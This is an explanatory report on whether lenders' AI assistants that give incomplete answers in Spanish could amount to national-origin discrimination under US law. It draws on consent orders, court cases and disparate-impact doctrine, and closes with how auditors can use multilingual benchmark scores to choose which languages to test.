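GE Capital Retail Bank, which became Synchrony Bank in June 2014, ran two mail campaigns for credit card customers who had fallen behind. One offered a credit of $25 to $100 to customers who caught up on three payments. The other let customers who were further behind settle their whole debt for 25 to 55 percent of the balance. Between January 2009 and March 2012, the bank left out otherwise eligible customers whose accounts noted a preference for Spanish or listed a mailing address in Puerto Rico. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2014),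 the bank did not send these customers the offers in any language, including English.

That last detail makes the case look like disparate treatment. If the bank's only problem had been lacking a Spanish letter, it could have sent the English one, which many of these customers could have read or asked someone to read to them. Instead, eligibility for debt relief depended on the note on the account. The CFPB's findings don't record the bank's reason. The customers were in no position to ask for it because, as Cordray observed at the time in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray*, they never knew they were missing anything.

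The CFPB used census figures to connect language with national origin. Among Hispanic people aged five and over, 34 percent spoke Spanish at home and spoke English less than very well, compared with 0.22 percent of non-Hispanic white people. Puerto Rico's residents were 99 percent Hispanic. So almost everyone the bank excluded was probably Hispanic, whereas men made up nearly two in five of the people disadvantaged in *Feeney*. But many Hispanic customers had no Spanish note on their accounts, and those outside Puerto Rico could still receive the offers, so the bank could have argued that it wasn't sorting by origin.

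The bank found the exclusion itself and reported it. About 108,000 borrowers were to receive $169 million in relief. Only $8 million of it was payments to customers, while $158 million reduced or cancelled debts the bank had already written off as uncollectable. Cordray said the bureau imposed no penalty for the exclusion because the bank had reported it and begun to compensate customers.

The case was settled, so it doesn't bind any court. The Justice Department's *Consent Order*, which resolved a parallel lawsuit, records that no court had made findings and that the bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order barred all exclusions from credit offers based on a Spanish note, but barred those based on a Puerto Rico address only where they were "impermissible". A lender might have a legitimate reason to treat an address differently, such as a local law, but the government apparently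 saw no comparable reason for the language note.

The legal theory was mixed from the start. In its announcement, the Justice Department alleged that the bank had excluded borrowers "due to their national origin" and called the discrimination blatant, which is how lawyers describe intentional discrimination. The CFPB found that the exclusion had no legitimate business need, which is a question from disparate-impact law. The bureau ended its order on 12 May 2025. Its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) gives two reasons: the bank had met its obligations, and the original order had "relied in part" on disparate impact, which the April 2025 executive order told agencies to abandon. "In part" implies that the case had another basis as well. A disparate-treatment claim on the same facts would still be credible today, though the main issue at trial would be the bank's reason for the exclusion,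 which was not recorded.

The American Express case is weaker evidence of intent. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2017) found that two American Express banks had given worse terms to customers in Puerto Rico and other US territories, and had left customers who preferred Spanish out of certain debt offers. The language part of the case was fairly small. From May 2012 to May 2014, the company excluded customers who preferred Spanish from an offer to reinstate a charge card once they had paid off the balance. The whole case involved about 222,000 people and $95 million in compensation.

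One finding was that American Express sent overdue accounts on its Puerto Rico cards to different collection agencies than overdue accounts on comparable cards in the states. Customers with the Puerto Rico cards paid an average of 73 percent of what they owed to settle, while customers with the comparable cards paid 55 percent. So a company can produce unequal service just by assigning two groups to different contractors. AI deployers now make a similar choice. For example, a lender might assign two languages to different models.

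When it announced the order, the CFPB said its review did not find intentional discrimination. It attributed the differences to separate business units managing the two sets of cards. American Express had reported the problem itself and paid no penalty. The bureau could still call the conduct unlawful because Regulation B then contained the effects test. Under the 2026 version, a finding of no intent would probably end the bureau's case. The CFPB's *American Express Centurion Bank and American Express Bank, FSB* docket shows that it closed the order in May 2019, long before the policy on disparate impact changed.

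Federal regulators may lose interest even in a case that clearly alleges intent. In 2023 the CFPB accused Citibank of singling out credit card applicants of Armenian origin, partly by using surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan" as a proxy. The bank paid a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to customers under an order that was due to last five years, but the law firm Orrick (2025) reported that the CFPB ended the order in its second year. A borrower with good evidence of intent may have to sue on her own or turn to a state.

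### When courts treat language as only language

GE Capital settled, so no judge decided whether a preference for Spanish can stand in for national origin. Judges who have faced similar questions have often said no. In the Second Circuit's *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), Hispanic applicants for federal disability benefits received rejection notices only in English. They said they had given up hearings or missed appeal deadlines because they couldn't understand the notices or the spoken instructions. Their loss was much like that of a borrower who misses a step in a hardship plan.

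The court dismissed the case. It found that the government had distinguished between people who spoke English and people who didn't, and said, "Language, by itself, does not identify members of a suspect class." Courts apply their strictest review when the government treats a suspect class, such as a racial group, unequally. The court saw at most a preference for English over all other languages. Applying *Feeney*, it added that foreseeable harm to Hispanic applicants was relevant but couldn't prove intent without other evidence. As recently as 2020, a federal court in Georgia repeated the Second Circuit's sentence about language.

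*Soberal-Perez* fits an English-only service better than the lender's assistant. The court worried that adding Spanish would merely shift the alleged discrimination to speakers of every other language. A lender that already offers Spanish has already chosen to add it. If its assistant works well in English, Korean and Polish but badly in Spanish, the lender can't explain the difference as a general preference for English, although the difference may have a technical explanation.

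*Garcia v. Gloor*, the case of the bilingual salesman in Texas, also went against the worker, but the Fifth Circuit acknowledged that an employer could use language as a "covert basis" for national-origin discrimination. The court found no sign of this in the employer's conduct. Of the company's 39 employees, 31 were Hispanic. The rule against Spanish didn't apply during breaks, or to yard workers who spoke no English. The trial judge had also accepted the company's business reasons, including that English-speaking customers disliked hearing conversations they couldn't follow.

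Employers with stricter rules have sometimes lost in court. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) won a case in Dallas against a company that had hired people for their Spanish and then banned them from speaking it even at lunch. The federal court held that the ban discriminated on the basis of national origin. But the EEOC also described a Ninth Circuit decision that rejected a challenge to another employer's rule, two votes to one, because the bilingual staff could comply with it. The law review article *English-Only Rules and the Right to Speak One's Primary Language* argues that Title VII should protect a person's primary language as part of national origin, partly because a second language is hard to learn. That argument is most persuasive for the people whose claims *Garcia* left open.

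The most useful guidance on proxies comes from *Hernández v. New York* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which a prosecutor had removed Latino jurors who spoke Spanish. He said he doubted that they would accept the official interpreter's version of Spanish testimony. The Court accepted this reason as neutral because it was based on how particular jurors had responded to his questions. In the lead opinion, four justices wrote that it would be "a quite different case" if he had simply not wanted Spanish speakers. They suggested that for some ethnic groups and in some communities, courts might treat proficiency in a language as a surrogate for race. According to the Court's summary of the decision, a judge may also find that a policy of removing everyone who speaks a language is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one.

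These cases suggest a practical test for telling a pretext from a neutral choice, which is whether the stated reason explains what the firm did. Having no Spanish translation explains why a customer got no letter in Spanish, but not why they got none in English. A model's unreliability in Spanish explains a warning or a transfer to a person, but not hiding a repayment plan from customers who write in Spanish. An auditor should also check whether the firm applies the reason to other languages with the same problem, and whether anyone wrote it down before a complaint arrived. Internal messages about unwanted customers, or a sudden departure from the firm's usual launch procedure, would suggest a pretext.

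### Five choices about an AI assistant

Courts don't seem to have decided yet whether a language gap in an AI assistant can be intentional discrimination, but older cases allow some predictions.

A borrower probably has her strongest claim when the lender switches off a feature in one language. Suppose the English assistant can enrol her in a hardship plan during the conversation, while the Spanish one only gives her a telephone number. The lender has a neutral reason if enrolment depends on a speech recognition system that failed its Spanish tests. But if enrolment is an ordinary form that would work the same way in either language, the lender has withheld a benefit because of language, much as GE Capital did. It would be worse if the feature stayed off when a customer whose account has a note saying she prefers Spanish wrote in English. An auditor can check for this in a few minutes by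 opening a test account with that note and writing only in English.

Sending Spanish questions to a cheaper model is also a deliberate choice based on language, and it resembles American Express's use of different collectors. But cost is a common and often genuine reason for doing so, especially since Spanish text usually needs more tokens. A lender that sends every language except English to the cheaper model could also rely on *Soberal-Perez*. The claim is therefore arguable but not strong. It is stronger if the lender sends only Spanish to the cheaper model while less common languages get the better one, or if the saving is trivial. If the cheaper model is just as good in Spanish, there is no gap to complain about.

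Releasing an assistant in an untested language is careless, but that doesn't prove intent to discriminate. A lender that never checked its assistant's Spanish answers may not know about the harm, and under *Feeney* even knowing about it wouldn't be enough to prove intent. The claim is weak unless something suggests that the lender avoided the test on purpose. For example, it might have tested every other language before launch and cancelled the Spanish test after an engineer warned that the results would be poor. Even then, the borrower would mainly have shown that the lender suspected a problem, and she would still need evidence that it wanted Spanish speakers to get worse service.

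A claim based on leaving a known gap unrepaired is only slightly better. *Feeney* covers decisions to reaffirm a policy as well as to adopt one, so the borrower can challenge the lender's decision to keep the assistant running after seeing the results. The lender will answer that repairs were expensive or that other work came first. The borrower would undermine that answer by showing that the lender found a gap of the same size in Portuguese and fixed it within a month at similar cost, but left the Spanish one alone for two years.

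Some firms may avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. That fear seems overdone for disparate treatment claims. Knowing about a gap doesn't by itself prove discriminatory purpose, and GE Capital and American Express both escaped penalties for their exclusions after reporting them. A firm runs a greater risk if it finds a gap and does nothing about it without recording why.

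### When the model itself treats people differently

The most novel problem arises when a model infers where a user comes from, using clues such as a name or a turn of phrase, and changes its answer. Two borrowers might send the lender the same question in the same English, and the one who signs as María Hernández might get four steps while the one who signs as Mary Miller gets all five. If repeated tests show the same pattern, language can't explain the difference, which follows a signal of national origin. If a human employee did this knowingly, it would be a clear case of disparate treatment.

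Whether a model's learned bias can count as the lender's intent is untested. The borrower could argue that a lender ordinarily answers for what its staff do at work, even when head office has forbidden it, and shouldn't escape liability by replacing them with software. She could also argue, from the first step in *Feeney*, that a system whose answers change when only the name changes isn't applying a neutral rule, so she shouldn't have to prove a hidden purpose. The Supreme Court's employment decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) offers some support. The Court read "because of" in Title VII to mean that the outcome would have been different if the protected characteristic had been different, and swapping the names tests that directly.

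The lender would reply that disparate treatment still requires somebody's intent. When a firm is liable for a biased employee's actions, the law attributes an actual person's motive to the firm. A model has no motive that courts recognise. It learned a statistical pattern from its training text, and perhaps nobody at the developer or the lender knew about it. The 2026 Regulation B strengthens this reply in credit cases because its test is what the creditor intended. Even if the developer knew about the pattern, that wouldn't automatically help the borrower, because the developer isn't her creditor.

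While the lender is unaware of the pattern, its reply will probably succeed under Regulation B. That changes if a test reveals the pattern and the lender keeps using the model. A lender that does nothing about an ordinary language gap is tolerating a system that is worse in Spanish, but this lender would be knowingly using one that sorts customers by apparent origin, which is much closer to adopting that sorting as its own. A court could still find that the lender acted in spite of the bias rather than because of it, so the claim remains uncertain, but it is much stronger than one based on untested Spanish answers.

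The borrower may not need a new legal theory if a person told the model to behave this way. A lender might, for example, give the assistant written instructions to adapt its advice to the customer's "cultural background", or to offer simpler options to people who seem to be immigrants. A court can then ask, in the usual way, why someone at the lender chose those words. An auditor should therefore keep every version of the instructions, along with the results of any name-swapping tests and the date each manager received them.

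## What a disparate-impact claim has to show

In a disparate-impact claim, the Spanish-speaking borrower doesn't have to prove why the lender set up its service as it did. She has to show that the service gives worse answers in Spanish, identify the practice that makes them worse, and show that this practice does more harm to people of her national origin than to other customers.

### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

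In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court read Title VII as covering practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required its manual workers to have a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two intelligence tests. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In the Supreme Court, the workers won without disputing the lower courts' finding that the company hadn't adopted the requirements in order to discriminate. The company could have kept its requirements by showing that they related to job performance, but it had no such evidence.

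Once claimants no longer had to prove intent, courts needed another way to separate unlawful practices from the many unequal results that employers do little to cause. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite people held most of the cannery jobs and white people most of the others. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough by itself, and that claimants must identify the specific practice that caused it. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but left this requirement in place, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts.

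The U.S. Supreme Court introduced a similar demand into housing law in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). The Project, a non-profit that helps low-income families find homes, complained that Texas gave too many housing tax credits to developments in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to developments in white suburbs. It relied on statistics. For example, 92 percent of the subsidised units in Dallas were in census tracts where fewer than half of the residents were white.

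Five of the nine justices agreed that the Fair Housing Act allows impact claims, but they required "robust causality". A claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant can point to a policy of the defendant that causes it. The justices feared that without this requirement, defendants would be held liable for inequalities they didn't create and might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. The Court added that a single decision, such as where to put one building, may not be a policy.

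The trial judge then dismissed the Project's claim because it hadn't shown that any state policy caused the disparity, according to the Texas Attorney General, whose office defended the state. The Project lost again in 2019, against the owners and managers of apartment complexes that refused federal rent vouchers. The Fifth Circuit found too few facts in the complaint to support robust causation, so that claim ended before trial (Justia, *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co*, 2019). Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that courts looking for a direct link between a policy and its effect now ignore the history of segregation.

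The borrower's task should be easier because a missing step in a Spanish answer comes from a system that one company runs today and can test, while where people live in Dallas reflects decades of choices by governments, banks and families.

### Three steps, and who must prove each

Courts usually divide a disparate-impact claim into three steps. Under HUD's regulation, as the U.S. Supreme Court summarised it, the claimant must first prove that a practice causes a discriminatory effect or predictably will. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant does, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. Title VII follows the same order, but at the second step the defendant must prove that the practice is job related and consistent with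 business necessity.

States can distribute these burdens differently. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) keep the three-step order for employment, public accommodations and contracting. In housing and housing finance, however, once the complainant has proved the harm, the business must prove both that its practice is necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026) reports that the state defended this partly by arguing that claimants have little insight into lenders' standards and automated tools. The borrower, for example, can't see which other models the lender considered or how they performed.

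The difference could decide a case where a business has shown that its assistant serves a legitimate need, but neither side can establish whether another model would have served that need with better Spanish answers. A mortgage lender would lose because it had to prove that there was no such alternative, while a hotel would win because the guest had to prove that there was one.

The housing rules cover servicing a loan and providing information about it, so they fit a question about a mortgage hardship plan. The order of proof for a car loan is less clear because the rules explicitly cover lending institutions but have no separate part on ordinary credit. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor remarks that they contain relatively little about lending.

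Each side must meet its burden with empirical evidence, which the rules define as evidence that isn't hypothetical or speculative. In the rules' example, a complainant can't prove that a hiring policy harms women just by naming women who didn't get the job and men who did, but she could use selection rates by gender and add the individual stories. By the same standard, a screenshot of one bad Spanish answer won't prove the borrower's claim, but graded answers to a matched set of English and Spanish questions might. The lender also can't rely on a vendor's assurance that its model is "multilingual."

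A New Jersey complainant can challenge a practice that will predictably cause harm once the business has approved or announced it. If the Spanish assistant drops a step in a pre-launch test and the lender approves the launch anyway, the test result could support a claim before any customer has used the assistant.

Federal officials want to make disparate-impact claims harder to win. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argued in June 2026 that an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. It would also require workers to offer proof of specific causation from the start and identify an equally effective alternative. Its constitutional concern, like HUD's about Title VI, is that a looser test pushes employers to make decisions based on race.

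Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the standard is in the text of Title VII and that the office offers no evidence of employers being forced to discriminate. Their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), adds that such opinions don't bind courts. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Husch Blackwell, advises employers to keep applying the established test. It also reports a warning from former EEOC leaders that the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use untested AI tools.

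The test could still change. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Supreme Court is about to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and that its ruling could affect employment cases. For now, the office's demand for specific causation is the least novel part of its opinion, and an auditor should expect any federal court to make the same demand.

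### Naming the practice

"Using AI" is too vague a practice to challenge. The borrower could identify several narrower practices at the lender, each of which needs different proof.

She might challenge the lender's choice of an assistant it had tested only in English. The lender could reply that buying software is a one-time decision, like choosing a site for a building. But the lender applies the assistant to every customer every day, which looks much more like a policy. Causation is harder to show, because skipping a test doesn't itself remove a step from an answer. She would have to show that a Spanish test would have revealed the gap and that the lender could have acted on the result. New Jersey's rules are more helpful to job applicants, because they recognise that using an inadequately tested hiring tool may have a disparate impact.

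If she challenges the removal of bilingual staff, the lender's own records may contain the proof. They may show, for example, that the share of Spanish-speaking customers who successfully applied for hardship plans fell sharply after the change, while the share of English-speaking customers who did so held steady. The timing would be good evidence that the change caused the drop, provided that nothing else, such as the plan's paperwork, changed in the same month.

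The third candidate is an English-only knowledge base, the collection of documents that an assistant searches before answering. This is the easiest cause to test. The auditor adds a good Spanish translation of the hardship guide, leaves the model and its instructions unchanged, and asks the same questions again, which can be done in an afternoon. If the missing step now appears, the English-only guide was probably responsible. If it doesn't, the auditor should look next at the model and the instructions. Courts in discrimination cases rarely get evidence this direct, because nobody can rerun a company's past hiring with one rule changed.

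Only the lender can run that experiment. The borrower can measure the gap from outside but not its cause, and the 2019 Fifth Circuit case shows that a court may dismiss her claim before she gets access to the system. Title VII lets a claimant challenge a decision-making process as a whole if its elements can't be separated for analysis. That exception may not help much with an assistant, because its documents, instructions and model can usually be separated.

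The lender may also blame the developer for training the model mostly on English text. The lender didn't create that imbalance, but it chose to make customers go through the model to reach the hardship plan. New Jersey's rules require a business whose practice relies on a vendor's system to take reasonable steps to ensure the system complies. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that even reasonable steps aren't a complete defence if they fail to prevent or reduce the discrimination.

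### A lost benefit or an annoyance

Spun Steak, a meat and poultry company in South San Francisco, was the defendant in the leading case on how serious a language-related harm must be. It had 33 workers, 24 of whom spoke Spanish. In 1990, after complaints that some of them were using Spanish to insult colleagues, the company told its staff to speak only English in connection with work. Priscilla Garcia and Maricela Buitrago, bilingual production-line workers, received warning letters for speaking Spanish and sued with their union.

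In *Garcia v. Spun Steak Company* (1993), the Ninth Circuit accepted that a disparate-impact claim can concern working conditions as well as hiring and promotion. But it required proof that the harm exists, is significant, and doesn't affect other staff to the same degree. Title VII doesn't reach rules that "merely inconvenience some employees", even if the inconvenience regularly falls on a protected group.

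The case concerned employment, but a court would probably draw a similar line for the lender's customers. Losing a hardship plan because of a missing step is plainly significant, while being addressed with the familiar form of "you" or waiting two seconds longer for a reply probably isn't. An incomplete answer that the borrower corrected herself, because a letter listed the missing document, falls somewhere in between.

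An auditor should follow a sample of enquiries through to their outcome. The lender's files may show how many applications arrived without proof of income, how many of those borrowers then lost the plan, and which of them had used the assistant in Spanish. The Ninth Circuit was strict about proof of harm. One Spun Steak worker spoke no English, but she testified that the English-only rule didn't bother her because she preferred to work in peace. The judges sent the case back for the trial court to determine whether the rule had harmed her.

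### From a language gap to a gap between groups

Because the federal statutes protect national origin rather than language, the borrower has to restate the gap as a difference between Hispanic customers and everyone else. That usually makes the gap smaller, as an example with invented figures shows. The lender receives hardship questions from 40,000 people in English, 15 percent of them Hispanic, and from 8,000 in Spanish, 97 percent of them Hispanic. The assistant gives a complete answer 90 percent of the time in English and 75 percent in Spanish.

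| Customers | Number asking | Complete answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, in English | 6,000 | 5,400 | 90% |
| Others, in English | 34,000 | 30,600 | 90% |
| Hispanic, in Spanish | 7,760 | 5,820 | 75% |
| Others, in Spanish | 240 | 180 | 75% |
| **All Hispanic customers** | 13,760 | 11,220 | 81.5% |
| **All others** | 34,240 | 30,780 | 89.9% |

A gap of 15 percentage points between languages produces a gap of 8.4 points between groups. About 56 percent of the Hispanic customers asked in Spanish, compared with 0.7 percent of the others, a difference of roughly 56 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by the language gap gives the group gap (0.56 × 15 = 8.4). This calculation works only if the assistant serves both groups equally well within each language, which an auditor should check.

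The same results can look mild or serious depending on which ratio an auditor uses. The ratio of success rates is 0.83 between languages (75 ÷ 90) but 0.91 between groups (81.5 ÷ 89.9), both above the 0.80 level used in a common US rule of thumb. But Hispanic customers get incomplete answers 18.5 percent of the time and others 10.1 percent, a failure ratio of 1.8. When most people succeed, the success ratio can be close to 1 even if one group fails much more often, so an auditor should report both the success and failure ratios.

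Restating the gap also makes the ratios depend on the share of English enquirers who are Hispanic. If that share were 40 percent instead of 15 percent, the success ratio would rise to 0.95 and the failure ratio would fall to 1.5. The lender would look fairer even though its Spanish answers were as bad as before.

*Spun Steak* gives the borrower a partial answer. The Ninth Circuit thought it "of no consequence" that some Hispanic employees didn't speak Spanish, because any harm from the rule would still fall disproportionately on Hispanic workers. Applying this approach to the lender means looking at who received the extra failures. If the Spanish answers had been as good as the English ones, 1,200 more people would have got complete answers. Hispanic customers make up 97 percent of those people but only 29 percent of everyone who asked. A court might still prefer to compare the overall rates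 for each group, so the borrower needs both calculations.

She also has to choose the right people to count. In hiring cases, courts look at qualified applicants rather than the whole population. The closest equivalent here is borrowers who could qualify for a hardship plan and tried to find out about it. Including every customer would hide the gap, because thousands of them never needed help. If the lender doesn't know its car-loan customers' ethnicity, the auditor will have to estimate it. New Jersey's rules list census and survey data among the evidence that may be relevant.

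### "They could have used English"

The bilingual workers lost in *Spun Steak*. The court, following *Garcia v. Gloor*, reasoned that they could readily comply with the English-only rule and still talk to each other on the job. The lender would similarly argue that a customer who reads English well can avoid the worse service by switching to English.

Suppose a court accepts this, and half of the lender's Spanish enquirers could easily have used English. The court would then treat that half as if they had received English-quality answers. The gap between Hispanic customers and others would fall from 8.4 points to 4.2, and the failure ratio from 1.8 to 1.4.

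The argument doesn't apply to people with limited English. Spun Steak's lawyer conceded that the rule would harm an employee who couldn't speak English. An auditor should therefore find out how well Spanish users read English, perhaps with a short survey, and report results separately for those who can't manage the paperwork in English.

Even for bilingual customers, the comparison with *Spun Steak* is weaker than it looks. Garcia and Buitrago knew about the rule and how to comply with it. A bilingual borrower who receives four steps out of five in Spanish doesn't know that the English answer has a fifth. The lender can't sensibly say she chose the worse answer when it offered her both languages and never told her that one was less reliable. Its argument would be much stronger if it had warned her clearly and she had carried on in Spanish.

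Some judges have rejected the idea of choice altogether. When the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, a dissenting judge wrote that the majority's analysis showed "a remarkable insensitivity to the facts and history of discrimination". The EEOC had taken a similar view since 1980, presuming that some English-only rules harm workers because of their national origin. The *Spun Steak* majority refused to apply that presumption, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported in August that the EEOC was expected to withdraw it. A claimant should therefore plan to prove the harm rather than rely on a presumption.

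### "Spanish is an extra"

The lender might also argue that it had no duty to offer Spanish, and that an imperfect Spanish assistant can't be harming Spanish speakers because it leaves them better off than an English-only one would. *Spun Steak* gives this argument some support, because the court held that an employer may define the limits of a privilege it chooses to grant.

A well-known reply comes from *Griggs*, where the U.S. Supreme Court recalled the fable of a stork and a fox who are offered milk. Which of them can drink depends on whether the milk comes in a flat dish or a tall jar, and the Court said equal opportunity requires that the vessel "be one all seekers can use". The passage suggests that the lender is looking at the wrong benefit. The milk is the hardship plan, which the lender offers to every eligible borrower, and the assistant is the vessel. But applying the fable literally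 would also rule out most English-only services, and courts have been unwilling to go that far.

The borrower can make a narrower argument that doesn't depend on the fable. This lender used to have bilingual staff, so the fair comparison is between the assistant and the service they provided. If those employees explained all five steps, the assistant made Spanish-speaking customers worse off, however it compares with an English-only service. An incomplete Spanish answer can even be worse than no Spanish answer, because a borrower who finds only English may ask her daughter to translate the complete English answer.

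Liability could well persuade some companies to drop Spanish altogether. The Supreme Court similarly warned in *Inclusive Communities* that the threat of lawsuits might stop developers from building homes for people on low incomes. The defence deserves the most weight when a lender never had Spanish-speaking staff, tells users that its Spanish assistant is limited, and gives them another way to get help. Telling users about the limits and offering other help also make them less likely to lose a plan by relying on an incomplete answer.

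## Using published benchmark scores to find languages at risk

A large lender's assistant will try to answer in almost any language a customer types. Testing one language properly takes fluent graders and money, so an auditor has to choose which languages to test. Published benchmark scores are a cheap place to start. A multilingual benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers put to many models in many languages. If a model does much worse in Yoruba than in Spanish on a school exam, it will probably explain a hardship plan worse in Yoruba too.

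A low benchmark score in a language is a reason to test a lender's service in that language, but it can't show that the service discriminates. A benchmark measures only the model, while the answers a borrower gets also depend on the lender's instructions and documents. If the lender's hardship guide is only in English, for example, the service can leave out a step when it answers in Spanish, even if the model's Spanish is excellent. A benchmark score also doesn't show what the borrower lost or which of the lender's practices caused the loss, both of which a court would want to know.

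For the same reasons, a good score can't clear the lender of discrimination, but a bad one may have some legal use. A lender that ignored the developer's own figures for a language would find it harder to claim it had no reason to expect problems.

### Translated exams and local exams

Many multilingual benchmarks are based on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. The questions are the same in every language, so an auditor can compare the scores directly. But a clumsy translation can make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the model, and the content remains largely American. The American content is a smaller problem for a US lender than for a Nigerian one, because the US lender's customers need answers about American loans.

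Other benchmarks use questions written for a particular region. INCLUDE covers dozens of languages, and MILU covers India. OpenAI worked with experts to build IndQA, which tests cultural understanding and reasoning in 12 languages and ten areas of knowledge. These tests reveal gaps in local knowledge that a translated American exam would miss. But the questions can differ between languages, so a low score in Tamil may only mean that the Tamil exam was harder.

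The answer format matters at least as much. Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice because a program can then grade them instantly. The model reads a question in Spanish and picks a letter, so its score doesn't measure whether it leaves out steps when it writes an explanation in Spanish, which is what went wrong at the lender. Tests that require written answers are closer to real service, but they cost more to grade and cover fewer languages.

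### What the laboratories publish

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gave Global-MMLU scores for four current models in 15 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable is the most capable of the four and Haiku the smallest.

| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
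| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 98.1% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On this exam, Spanish scores are close to English scores whichever model the lender buys. Yoruba scores depend heavily on the model, so a lender that saves money by choosing Haiku takes on a much larger risk in Yoruba than in Spanish.

Reporting scores as a percentage of the English score makes gaps look small. Suppose, for example, that Haiku gets 90 percent of the questions right in English. If its Yoruba score is 87 percent of that, it gets 78.3 percent right in Yoruba, and its wrong answers rise from 10 in every 100 to about 22.

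The test conditions are also favourable. Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. A deployer pays for that reasoning and may choose a lower setting. The scores also omit questions that safety filters blocked or the model didn't answer. These make up as much as 1.7 percent of the questions for any one score, slightly more than Fable's whole shortfall in Yoruba. If the filters blocked more questions in Yoruba than in English, the table would omit failures that a customer would notice.

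OpenAI's newest published scores by language seem to be a year old. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has no section on multilingual performance. The earlier *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports GPT-5.2 Thinking's scores on professional translations of MMLU into 14 languages. The model got 91.3 percent right in Spanish, 88.0 percent in Swahili and 80.8 percent in Yoruba, so it was wrong more than twice as often in Yoruba as in Spanish. The card gives no English score for comparison. GPT-5 had scored almost the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking in each of these three languages, so the newer version brought Yoruba speakers no real improvement on this test.

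Scores also go out of date. An earlier version of Anthropic's page listed older models that reached between 52.7 and 80.3 percent of their English score in Yoruba. That table used a different translation of the exam, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference from today's figures. An auditor should look up the exact model and version the lender uses.

The strongest models now get nearly every benchmark question right. *System Card*, a reader's summary on the forum Hacker News, lists averages of 93.2 percent on Global-MMLU, 92.9 percent on MILU and 90.5 percent on INCLUDE for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in June. Some of the remaining errors probably come from faulty questions, and scores this high leave little room for a gap between languages to appear. A Spanish score that is 99.8 percent of the English score may mean only that the test has become too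 easy to reveal a problem in Spanish.

### The same languages tend to come last

The ranking of languages seems more stable than their scores. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) compared seven downloadable models from four developers on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Nine benchmarks tested mainly knowledge, and six tested reasoning, such as arithmetic and common sense.

They first ranked the languages from best to worst by each model's scores. A statistic called Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across the benchmarks, with a median of about 0.75. An auditor can therefore get some idea of a model's weak languages from the results of other models.

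The researchers sorted the languages into five tiers by how much digital material was available in each. The average score rose with every tier, from 42 percent in the lowest to 47, 53, 60 and then 70 percent.

A raw average can mislead, though, because a language may look weak only because it appears in a hard benchmark. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore split each score into parts:

score = overall average + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

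For example, if the overall average is 60, a hard benchmark might take off 10 points, a strong model might add 15 and a poorly resourced language might take off 8, which gives an expected score of 57. In the actual data, the language effects had a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 7.8 points for knowledge and 8.8 for reasoning.

The researchers then asked how much of this variation they could predict from facts about the language. They used its resource tier, writing system and family, and its distance from English in grammar, sound and geography. Their measure is:

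share explained = 1 − (standard deviation left over)² ÷ (original standard deviation)²

Accounting for these facts reduced the standard deviation of knowledge scores from 7.8 to 3.5 points, so they explain about four-fifths of the variation (1 − 3.5² ÷ 7.8² ≈ 0.8). For reasoning, the published share of variation explained is 92 percent. Both estimates are uncertain, with 90 percent ranges of 57 to 93 percent for knowledge and 73 to 99 percent for reasoning. In a separate check, a program that predicted scores for languages it hadn't seen was off by about 4 points for knowledge and 7 for reasoning. An auditor can therefore make a rough guess at the score of a language that has no published one.

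The guess can still be wrong for the lender's model. A fuller version of the analysis allowed each model to have its own strong and weak languages, and these differences typically moved a score by about five points. Splitting words into more tokens also lowered some models' scores by several points more than others'. The best single predictor was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English, but a lender that rents a closed model can't measure that.

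A model's general strength accounted for two-thirds of the variation in scores on the knowledge tests but only 13 percent on the reasoning tests, where 46 percent came from particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks. A model that does well at multilingual arithmetic may be mediocre at common-sense reasoning, so an auditor should use the benchmark closest to the lender's service and ignore any combined "reasoning" average.

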